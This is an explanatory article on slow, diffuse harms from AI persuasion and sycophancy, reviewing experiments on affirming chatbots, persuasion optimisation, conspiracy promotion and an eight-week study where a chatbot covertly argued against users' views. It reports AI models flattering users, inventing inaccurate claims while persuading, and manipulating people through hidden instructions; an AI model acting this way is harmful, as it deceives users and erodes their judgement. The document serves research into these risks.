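# Diffuse long-run harms from AI persuasion and behavioural nudging

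## What diffuse, slow harm from AI influence means

AI systems influence what people believe, buy, write and decide. Sometimes a company or campaign built them to do this, but often the influence is a by-product of the system being helpful or agreeable. Diffuse long-run harm is damage that this influence might spread thinly across many people over months or years, without any single event that anyone could point to. How much of it occurs is still largely unknown, because most experiments so far have lasted minutes or weeks.

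*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives a simple case, as an illustration rather than a finding. Someone has fallen out with another person and keeps asking an AI assistant whether the quarrel proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no content rule, so a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would pass them all. Over many sessions, though, the assistant keeps affirming the same account, in terms that increasingly match what the user has already accepted, and the user finds it harder to consider other readings of the quarrel.

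Part of this harm has experimental support. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people chat for eight rounds about a real past conflict with a model set up either to affirm the user's actions or not to. People who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point further in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. The tendency to affirm users when that is not warranted is called sycophancy, and training on users' approval can strengthen it. The version published in *Science* in 2026 adds a third experiment, for 2,405 participants in all. But the live chats yielded only intentions, which people stated straight after one conversation. They don't show whether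 the conflicts had healed a month later, which is what matters for slow harm.

Many people could have such conversations. ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November 2026, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That was up from 900 million in late February, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*.

### Persuasion, manipulation, nudges and incidental influence

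Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether by good arguments or bad ones. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, misrepresents information or hides its purpose, in ways likely to degrade a person's own decision-making. Threats count as coercion, not persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite the medical evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

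Many definitions of manipulation between people depend on intent, which makes them hard to apply to machines. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes two ways around this problem. One is to ignore intent and look only at effects, but this groups random errors with falsehoods that the system produces whenever instructions or rewards favour them. The other is to treat that sensitivity to instructions and rewards as a practical substitute for intent. According to the European Commission's *Recital 29*, the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative practices can apply even if a provider does not intend to cause significant harm, and the harm may accumulate over time.

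A nudge is a change in how options are presented that alters choices without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. The standard example is a default setting. In conversation, the option that an assistant mentions first may have a similar effect. Researchers classify nudges differently. El-Sayed and colleagues list defaults, anchoring and framing among the mechanisms of AI persuasion. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), treats nudging as related to manipulation but distinct from it. On the definitions above, a nudge becomes manipulative only if it also deceives, hides its purpose or exploits a weakness, and a default that users can see and easily change need not do any of these.

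Incidental influence is an effect on users that neither a model's developer nor its deployer, the business that offers it to the public, intended. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) examines the detail and confidence of AI answers, and its findings suggest that answers can change how firmly people hold a view even when nobody meant them to. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) raises the possibility that an update that changes how a model communicates about a topic could shift many users' beliefs in the same direction. The quarrel is also an example of incidental influence, because nobody at the company wanted the user to trust people less.

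### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is damage that the influence itself does to a person's autonomy or capacity to reason, and on their account manipulation always involves some of it, whatever the outcome. Outcome harm is damage that follows from the resulting belief or action. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, an assistant might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might go on to develop an eating disorder. Persuading people to count calories may also help one of them reach a healthy weight but cause another, who is already underweight, to lose more.

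El-Sayed and colleagues prefer to focus on the process of influence because its outcomes vary so much from person to person. People widely agree that manipulation is wrong, and developers can look for it in a model's outputs. People whose biases have been exploited are also more likely to choose badly, so curbing manipulation should prevent many bad outcomes.

That last step is an empirical claim, and Akbulut and colleagues tested something close to it. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, people discussed public policy, finance or health with a model pursuing a covert goal. The researchers counted the model's manipulative cues and measured whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the model's success. For ethical reasons the studies could not cause real harm, so they measured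 stand-ins, such as small commitments of money. Even so, the result makes it risky to infer outcomes from a count of manipulative cues.

For slow harm, outcome harm matters more than process harm. The assistant in the quarrel doesn't need to have a hidden aim. El-Sayed and colleagues classify sycophancy as a way of building trust and rapport, which carries some risk of process harm but also serves honest persuasion. Any harm would probably occur in the user's life, which transcripts don't record.

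### When a changed mind counts as harm

Advice is meant to change minds, and people seek out persuasion when they sign up for coaching or a weight-loss programme. An AI assistant may also leave someone more confident or less lonely. Li and colleagues therefore insist that anyone alleging harm must specify an adverse outcome and examine how it relates to AI use. In practice, this also requires a comparison and a time span.

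A user who becomes surer of their side in a quarrel may well be right, so the added certainty is not bad in itself. To find cases where affirmation was doubtful, Cheng and colleagues took posts from a Reddit forum where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven AI models still sided with the writer 51% of the time, on average. The community's vote is a usable standard, but it is contestable because, as the researchers note, human judgements from such sources probably reflect American norms.

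The comparison matters because an assistant can only be worse than some alternative, such as a more neutral assistant, a loyal friend who would also have taken the user's side, or nobody at all. Findings can also change with small differences in what a study measures. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,099 people in which one conversation with a sycophantic AI, compared with a neutral one, did not make people blame the other party to a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. This is compatible with the fall in willingness to make amends that Cheng and colleagues found, because a user can become less inclined to apologise without thinking any worse of the other person.

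A conversation with an AI can bring relief at first and regret a year later, or have a strong effect that disappears within days. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic AI felt better after their conversations than people who used a neutral one, but reported less satisfaction with their interactions with other people over the period. A study that ended after the first conversation would have found only the benefit.

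### Diffuseness and latency

This kind of harm is both diffuse and slow. Harm is diffuse when it falls on many people, so that each person's share is small or hard to trace to its cause. It is slow, or has latency, when it appears some time after people are exposed to the cause. Either property can occur without the other. A shopping assistant that steers a million customers to a slightly more expensive product in one afternoon does diffuse harm with no delay. A single user who withdraws from friends over a year of confiding in a chatbot suffers slow harm, but a relative might notice it and guess the reason. When harm is both diffuse and slow, it is not obvious who was harmed or when.

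Slow harm can come from how interactions build on one another, not just from many small failures. Li and colleagues point out that repetition can make a claim seem more credible, that a request may persuade better once trust has grown, and that details a user disclosed on separate occasions reveal more when combined. The order of events also matters, and a later reply can undo an earlier mistake. Counting bad answers would miss these effects. Working out how far small effects add up, and when they fade or cancel out, takes both arithmetic and evidence.

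The idea that harm can accumulate also appears in the debate on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, brings catastrophe. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to a slowly boiling frog and to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. In the scenario she imagines for 2040, manipulation by AI assistants is one of several threats, along with surveillance, insecurity and economic upheaval.

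Her hypothesis requires the disruptions to reinforce one another, as well as a threshold and a trigger, while diffuse harm can occur without any of these. A population that grew a little lonelier, or a little more confident in its mistaken beliefs, would have suffered diffuse harm even if nothing ever collapsed. Evidence of such harm would therefore be only weak evidence of existential harm.

### Why such harm is easy to overlook

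Li and colleagues' central claim, which they call the trajectory neglect thesis, is that safety work underestimates harms that depend on trajectories when it prioritises vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. A trajectory is the whole history of someone's use of an AI system, including how the person changes along the way. Li and colleagues base their argument on three difficulties and present no new data.

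Diffuse, slow harm from AI influence is hard to see. A safety team can copy and share a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of willingness to hear other views leaves no comparable record. The cause is even harder to establish. If a user grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the isolation may be driving the use, or both. The harm is also harder to measure than a bad output, which can be tested with a target behaviour and a scoring rule, because researchers must decide which outcome in people's lives to follow, for how long and against what baseline. An average may hide a subgroup that fares badly, and a careless search through subgroups will produce false alarms. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* cautions that even a plain question about opinions can miss a change, since people may hold the same position as before with more or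 less conviction.

None of this shows that the harm exists. Li and colleagues argue that a risk can be significant even if it is hard to see, but they also say that repeated use is not harmful in itself, and that social media can suggest mechanisms to investigate but cannot prove that AI has the same effects. Only the right study can distinguish a harm that nobody can see from one that does not exist. Jones and Bergen raise the sceptical possibility that AI may add little to what advertisers and campaigners already do, because its messages are no better than the best human ones or because messages on opposing sides cancel out.

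Governments have to decide whether to act before they have conclusive data, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting may leave people exposed. The wait is longer for harms that appear more slowly.

### How to read the experiments

Randomised trials, which assign people to conditions by chance, are the best way to identify the cause of a harm. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in loneliness, temperament and everything else, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the condition. Li and colleagues cite a four-week study by Fang and colleagues that randomly assigned people to different types of chatbot. The type had no significant effect on the measured outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse.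 Because the study did not randomise the amount of use, heavier use may have caused their trouble or been a response to it.

In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found that average satisfaction with real-world social interactions was 5.51 on a seven-point scale among people with the sycophantic AI and 5.70 among people with the neutral one. The gap of 0.19 points equals 0.20 standard deviations (SD), the usual unit for effect sizes, which measures how much people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. No one could detect that by looking at a single user. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of this size small, regardless of how many people it affects or how long it lasts.

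The same trial found no statistically significant difference in the time people spent with others (0.03 SD), meaning that chance could easily have produced the gap. A trial with 1,364 people in four groups can make a large drop in social time very unlikely, but it cannot rule out a tiny one.

Because participants do not always follow instructions, many trials report an intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a condition, whether or not people took up the treatment. Suppose that 1,000 people receive access to an affirming assistant and 400 never open it. If satisfaction falls by 0.20 SD among the 600 who use it and stays the same among the rest, the intent-to-treat effect is a fall of 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.12 SD. Analysing only the 600 users could bring back the bias that random assignment removed, because people who open the assistant may have been lonelier from the start.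 The intent-to-treat effect estimates what happens when a product reaches a population in which some people ignore it, so it probably underestimates the effect on someone who talks to the assistant every night.

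## How small effects add up across people and over time

An intent-to-treat effect is an average for one group at one moment. A rough estimate for a whole population multiplies four quantities:

population effect = people reached × exposure rate × effect per exposure × persistence

The exposure rate is the share of people who encounter the influence in ordinary use, and persistence is the fraction of the effect that remains after a given time.

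In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on a universal basic income. The covert instruction raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points, and it shifted those people's views by an estimated 0.068 SD. If a provider did the same to a million users, these figures imply an average shift of 0.51 × 0.068, or about 0.035 SD, close to the 0.034 SD measured across everyone assigned to that chatbot. If 60% of the effect lasted three weeks, 0.021 SD would remain.

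The formula is easy to misuse. The measured 0.034 SD is already an intent-to-treat effect, so multiplying it by the exposure rate would account for unexposed users twice. The opposite mistake is to measure the effect of a conversation that people were paid to have and apply it to every user, which assumes an exposure rate of 100%.

### Repeated exposure

Effects can build up when a new exposure arrives before the last one has worn off. Let A(t) be the accumulated effect just after the exposure in week t, r the fraction that survives from one week to the next, and d the fresh effect of each exposure. Then

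A(t) = r A(t−1) + d

The total effect, A, rises until the amount lost each week equals the amount gained. If a fraction r of the effect remains from one week to the next and each week adds d, then A = rA + d at that point, so the effect levels off at d/(1−r).

A second test by Velez and colleagues gives values for d and r. People discussed social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD of that shift remained three weeks later. That is 60% of the original effect, so at a constant rate of decay about 84% would carry over from each week to the next (the cube root of 0.60). With one such conversation every week, the effect would reach 0.53 SD after four weeks and 0.80 SD after eight, and would level off near 1.1 SD (0.168/0.156). The average user would then think better of social media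 than about 86% of people did at the start.

That is hard to believe, and the forecast is sensitive to error in the three-week estimate, which has a standard error of 0.04 SD. Lowering the estimate by that amount would put the ceiling at about 0.6 SD, and raising it by the same amount would put it at about 3 SD. Two measurements also cannot show whether the rate of decay is constant. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk to 14% of its original size when researchers contacted participants again. If 84% of the effect remained after each week, it would take about twelve weeks to shrink that much. The same paper's study of charitable donations found no detectable effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later.

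The bigger problem is assuming that effects simply add up. They can saturate, since someone who has heard the best arguments for social media will be persuaded less by hearing them again, and someone who already gives the top rating on a survey cannot go higher. People may also habituate, responding less and less to a repeated stimulus. Friends, news and rival chatbots may push the other way, and users who sense an agenda may discount what they hear.

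The table compares simple addition with two hypothetical alternatives. Under saturation, each new effect shrinks as the total approaches a limit of 0.5 SD. Under habituation, each new effect is half the size of the one before.

| Week | Simple addition | Saturation | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 SD | 0.17 SD | 0.17 SD |
| 4 | 0.53 SD | 0.32 SD | 0.22 SD |
| 8 | 0.80 SD | 0.34 SD | 0.12 SD |
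| 26 | 1.06 SD | 0.34 SD | 0.01 SD |

With habituation, the effect peaks in the third week and then fades even though the conversations continue. Researchers could not distinguish these three possibilities by studying one conversation. They also could not rule out a fourth, in which growing trust makes each conversation more persuasive than the last and simply adding up equal effects underestimates the total.

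Researchers therefore have to test whether effects add up. During the eight weeks of covert persuasion, weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for the topic had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but the effect on them was no larger. But even the top third averaged fewer than two such conversations, so these results are weak evidence about daily influence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tests this more directly by comparing a trial in which 2,028 British adults had 21 AI sessions over four weeks with another in which 1,506 adults had one session and returned a month later. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset covering 770 Italian adults over four waves of conversations, lets researchers follow changes from session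 to session.

### Small shifts and extreme cases

Suppose a million people's scores on some attitude follow a bell curve, and everyone's score rises by 0.034 SD. Before the shift, 2.28% of them scored more than 2 SD above the average. Afterwards, 2.47% are above that threshold, which is about 1,900 more people. The group has grown by 8%, although nobody's attitude has changed enough for a friend to notice. The group beyond 3 SD grows by 12%, but that is only about 160 people.

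This calculation takes only the size of the shift from Velez and colleagues. Their chatbot argued against each participant's existing opinion, which would tend to pull people away from the extremes. The calculation also assumes that everyone moves equally. If only undecided people change their minds, the far end of the curve doesn't move. The extra 1,900 people matter only if crossing the line leads to harm, for instance if people with that much distrust of medicine stop seeing a doctor.

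The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose based a theory of prevention on similar arithmetic. He pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In his figures for Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 births, compared with 13 or more for mothers aged 40 and over. Yet the younger mothers had about half of the affected babies, because they had 78% of all babies. A preventive measure can therefore greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part, which Rose called the prevention paradox. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* observes that public support for such measures may be weak as a result.

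Diffuse harm from AI could follow the same pattern. Suppose an assistant causes 1 in 1,000 of its 950,000 ordinary users to lose a close friendship, and 1 in 100 of its 50,000 isolated users. The ordinary users would lose 950 friendships and the isolated users 500, so safeguards for isolated users alone would miss about two-thirds of the harm. But if the risk for isolated users were 1 in 20, they would lose 2,500 friendships, and protecting them would be the obvious priority.

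Diseases differ in how many of their cases arise among people at normal risk. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, followed a population for 29 years and found that most dementia cases arose in this group. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes that targeting can be more efficient when a high-risk group produces many of the cases. Whether AI influence resembles dementia in this way is an open question that cannot be answered from average effects.

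Rose's work is also relevant to detecting such harms. Marmot explains in *Economic and social determinants of disease* that if everyone in a population had smoked the same amount, comparing its members would not reveal that smoking causes lung cancer. Researchers would have to compare that population with one that smoked less. If nearly everyone used similar AI assistants to a similar extent, comparing users could miss a harm that affected them all.

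### Why influence from a shared model may not cancel out

Much of the influence people have on one another cancels out. Suppose that 10,000 people each take advice from a different friend, and that the friends push them independently in random directions, typically by 0.1 SD. The typical shift in the population's average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so it is only 0.1/√10,000, or 0.001 SD. If all 10,000 people instead consult one model that pushes them 0.1 SD in the same direction, the average moves by the full 0.1 SD. If the pushes are partly correlated, with correlation ρ, the typical shift in a large population is about 0.1 × √ρ. A correlation of 0.25 therefore gives a shift of 0.05 SD, fifty times as much as with independent friends.

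Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. One person who kept making the same claims would have reached a few acquaintances. Human influences are also partly correlated, since television channels, political parties and churches each address many people at once, but a widely used model can push in the same direction across millions of private conversations on unrelated subjects.

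An AI model's influence would cancel out if its errors varied at random from one conversation to the next, or if rival models with opposite leanings had similar numbers of users. Competition would help less if the rivals had all picked up the same leaning from similar training data.

A sycophantic model pushes users towards views they already hold, so it may drive people further apart without changing the average opinion. Anyone who tracked only the average would miss this effect. If the standard deviation of opinions grew by 3.4% and the average stayed the same, about 3,800 more people per million would lie beyond the old two-standard-deviation line at each end.

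### Do small effects matter?

Psychologists have argued about how small effects add up for about forty years. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, calculated how much differences in skill between professional baseball players explain the variation in whether a single attempt at a hit succeeds. He put the players' average success rate at 0.270, with a standard deviation of 0.025. The variance due to skill is 0.025², and the total variance of a hit-or-miss event is 0.270 × 0.730, so skill accounts for about 0.3%. The median guess among staff and graduate students he asked in Yale's psychology department was 25%.

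Abelson explained that skill matters over a season, not in a single attempt. By his formula, skill explains about 64% of the differences between players' averages over 550 attempts, because luck largely averages out. Marmot gives a medical parallel from a study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and employment level explained only 7% of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer, yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. A low percentage of explained variance is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a cause.

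But baseball is an unusually favourable case. A hit stays on the record, so r equals 1, and the scoring adds hits together by definition. Changes in attitude fade, and they may not add up. Abelson himself required the effect to be reliably above zero and to have substantial potential to accumulate.

In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) apply his argument to everyday life. They consider a correlation of 0.05 very small for a single event but think it could matter before long. Their example is an agreeable student who has 20 social encounters a day, each going slightly better because of her personality, and who will have 550 of them in less than a month. A correlation of 0.05 is equivalent to a gap of about 0.1 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, which is three times the effect of the covert persuasion.

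Funder and Ozer accept that habituation and recovery can stop an effect from growing, but point out that its consequences may still accumulate. Someone with a miserable job may recover every night and still be slightly more likely to quarrel with their spouse each evening. This is their best argument, because it works even when r is low. An assistant's influence on a user who has fallen out with a friend might fade within a week, but if the user refuses an apology during that week, the friendship may not recover.

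Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) argued that small effects are as basic to psychology as they are to genetics and can become meaningful at scale and over time. In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) replied that such claims need evidence, or at least reasoning that someone could prove wrong. They noted that researchers have claimed that the small effects of implicit bias accumulate but have not been able to show it.

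Primbs and colleagues also object to an often-cited example, the correlation of only 0.03 between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack. They compare aspirin to a bulletproof vest, which has a tiny average effect across millions of people because few of them get shot. Aspirin likewise helps a few people a lot, whereas most participants in a psychology experiment could have responded to the treatment. The covert persuasion experiment falls between the two. Its average effect was small partly because many participants never encountered the argument, but even those who did moved by only 0.068 SD.

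Anvari, Kievit and colleagues argue in *Not all effects are indispensable* that anyone who claims a small effect matters should name what would amplify it and explain why habituation, resistance or a return to normal would not cancel it. Anyone who dismisses the effect should explain why it would be cancelled rather than amplified. Effects can spread between people, as when messages that encouraged Facebook users to vote also affected the voting of their close friends. They can also disappear or reverse when a programme is extended to new groups. American agencies offered poorer couples marriage programmes based on research with middle-class couples, and the programmes helped at one site, made no difference at six and did harm at another.

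Their standard is fair, and it supports the claim that small effects add up across people more than the claim that they add up over time. If an average effect is real and the outcome matters, estimating the total effect on a large population takes little more than multiplication. Forecasting how the effect grows over months also requires a reliable value for r and evidence that repeated effects add up, and studies of single conversations provide neither.

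## Political persuasion: one conversation compared with months of use

Researchers have measured AI persuasion more often in politics than in most other areas. Most of their experiments pay people to discuss an issue for a few minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and opinions often move a good deal. When Velez and colleagues instead hid the persuasion within two months of everyday use, opinions hardly moved. How much we can learn about slow harm from the short experiments depends on why the results differ.

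### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of single-conversation experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for a particular position, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved people about 9 points further than a control group. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

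Larger models were more persuasive, but training with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. Telling the model about the person it was addressing added about 0.4 points, a small effect given the public worry about personalised propaganda. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart.

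Hackenburg and colleagues also optimised models for persuasion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, selected the one it predicted would shift the person most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone without a large budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot. Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27%.

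The most effective instruction told the model to supply facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. So did deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing personal experiences. Across the conditions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

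*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a later set of experiments from some of the same researchers, gives better evidence that the number of claims matters. The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than they did. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

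Nobody has shown that the quantity of information fully explains persuasion when money is involved. In the same project, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. People rated the AI higher on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, so it is not possible to tell from the ratings which one worked.

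Persuasion also depends on how the listener behaves. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed, so they may have seen little point in trying to change it. One of the topics was whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may defend their political views harder than their views on exercise.

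### Accuracy and conspiracy theories

Packing more claims into a conversation tends to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

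The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause, since instructing a model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Listeners were still poor at detecting false claims. In the contest with human experts, people's sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

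Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard version of GPT-4o had nearly the same effects. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false, so on average the model had no detectable advantage when it argued for the truth.

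Debunking did have an advantage in other respects. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The fourth experiment asked people to write a social media post and say whether they would share it. After debunking, the proportion who said they would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Nobody published anything, but the gap suggests people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe.

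A developer can also make a model less effective at promoting conspiracy theories without making it much worse at debunking them. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, promotion raised belief by just 4.6 points, while debunking worked about as well as before. Under this instruction, the model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which would be difficult for a fact-checker to flag.

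Newer models differed sharply, even though all were explicitly allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points.

### How long the effect lasts

A month after their conversations with GPT-4o, participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues retained between 36% and 42% of the original change. In the contest with experts, 2,782 people rated the same issues again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's influence did not fade sooner than the human persuaders' influence, even though fast, dense messages leave little time for reflection.

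In the social media test by Velez and colleagues, the favourable chatbot's effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 SD in the first three weeks and stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD from the fifth week to the eighth. By the ninth week it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant. The change in one specific belief faded less than the change in overall attitude. Until the eighth week, people remained about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health. This result comes from one survey item in an unregistered pilot, but it suggests that an impression of the facts might outlast the opinion it supported.

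These figures are also evidence against a constant rate of decay. If an effect kept fading at the pace of the first three weeks, 2% of it would remain after five months, but 14% remained in the follow-up of the contest with experts. The topics and participants differed, and the estimate is imprecise, but the pattern is consistent with an effect that fades quickly at first and then persists at a low level.

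Corrections can remove the effect much faster. Costello and colleagues told every participant the model had misled that it had deceived them, and had the false claims rebutted in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. Because every misled participant received this correction straight away, the study could not show how long a false belief would last without one. Outside an experiment, someone who picks up a false claim from a chatbot may never receive a correction.

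### Eight weeks of covert argument

To study everyday use, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service. It had web search, voice and file uploads, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another assistant could transfer their preferences.

Participants had the first four weeks to get used to the service. They earned money for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and their average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In survey experiments, by contrast, participants start debating an unfamiliar chatbot immediately.

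In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups. For 1,422 users, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against whatever the person already thought about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The instruction limited this to one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation turned to a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. This was manipulation, even if the arguments were sound, because the purpose was hidden.

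The other 1,738 people used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. The researchers paid all participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. In the final survey, 632 of the people who had used the unmodified chatbot had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of a basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

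A basic income should have been a favourable topic for persuasion. American politicians seldom discuss it, so many voters have no firm view of it, and it has attracted interest in both parties. It also comes up naturally when people talk about money and work. AI companies have a plausible motive to promote it as a response to jobs lost to AI.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
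|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

The overt conversation shifted people's views about ten times as much. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from roughly zero to 0.069 SD, so the true effect could be negligible or twice the estimate. The shift of one percentage point in support for the payment was not statistically significant. Weekly surveys on a single question gave estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD. None of these was clearly different from zero, and there was no sign of a rise over time.

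The timing of the questions favours the overt conversation, because people answered them immediately after it but weeks after some of the covert arguments. If the overt effect faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in Britain, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, which would still be four times the covert effect. Timing alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

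To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments guarantee the first step by exposing people to a persuasive chatbot. In everyday use, either step can fail, and both failed in this experiment.

The covert chatbot mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the covert group had never encountered the subject. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see it, so for all three groups they added an economic news story to each user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the subject at least once, but the researchers estimated that reaching that level without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks. A real campaign of this kind could therefore reach well below 60% of users over eight weeks.

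Other political subjects would have given the AI even fewer chances to persuade people. On the service, 0.04% of conversations included a question about abortion, 0.3% about immigration and 0.7% about the war in Iran. Economic problems came up in 1.8%, and everyday money and work in 4.5%. Only about 0.7% concerned the 2026 midterm elections, although the experiment ended weeks before the vote.

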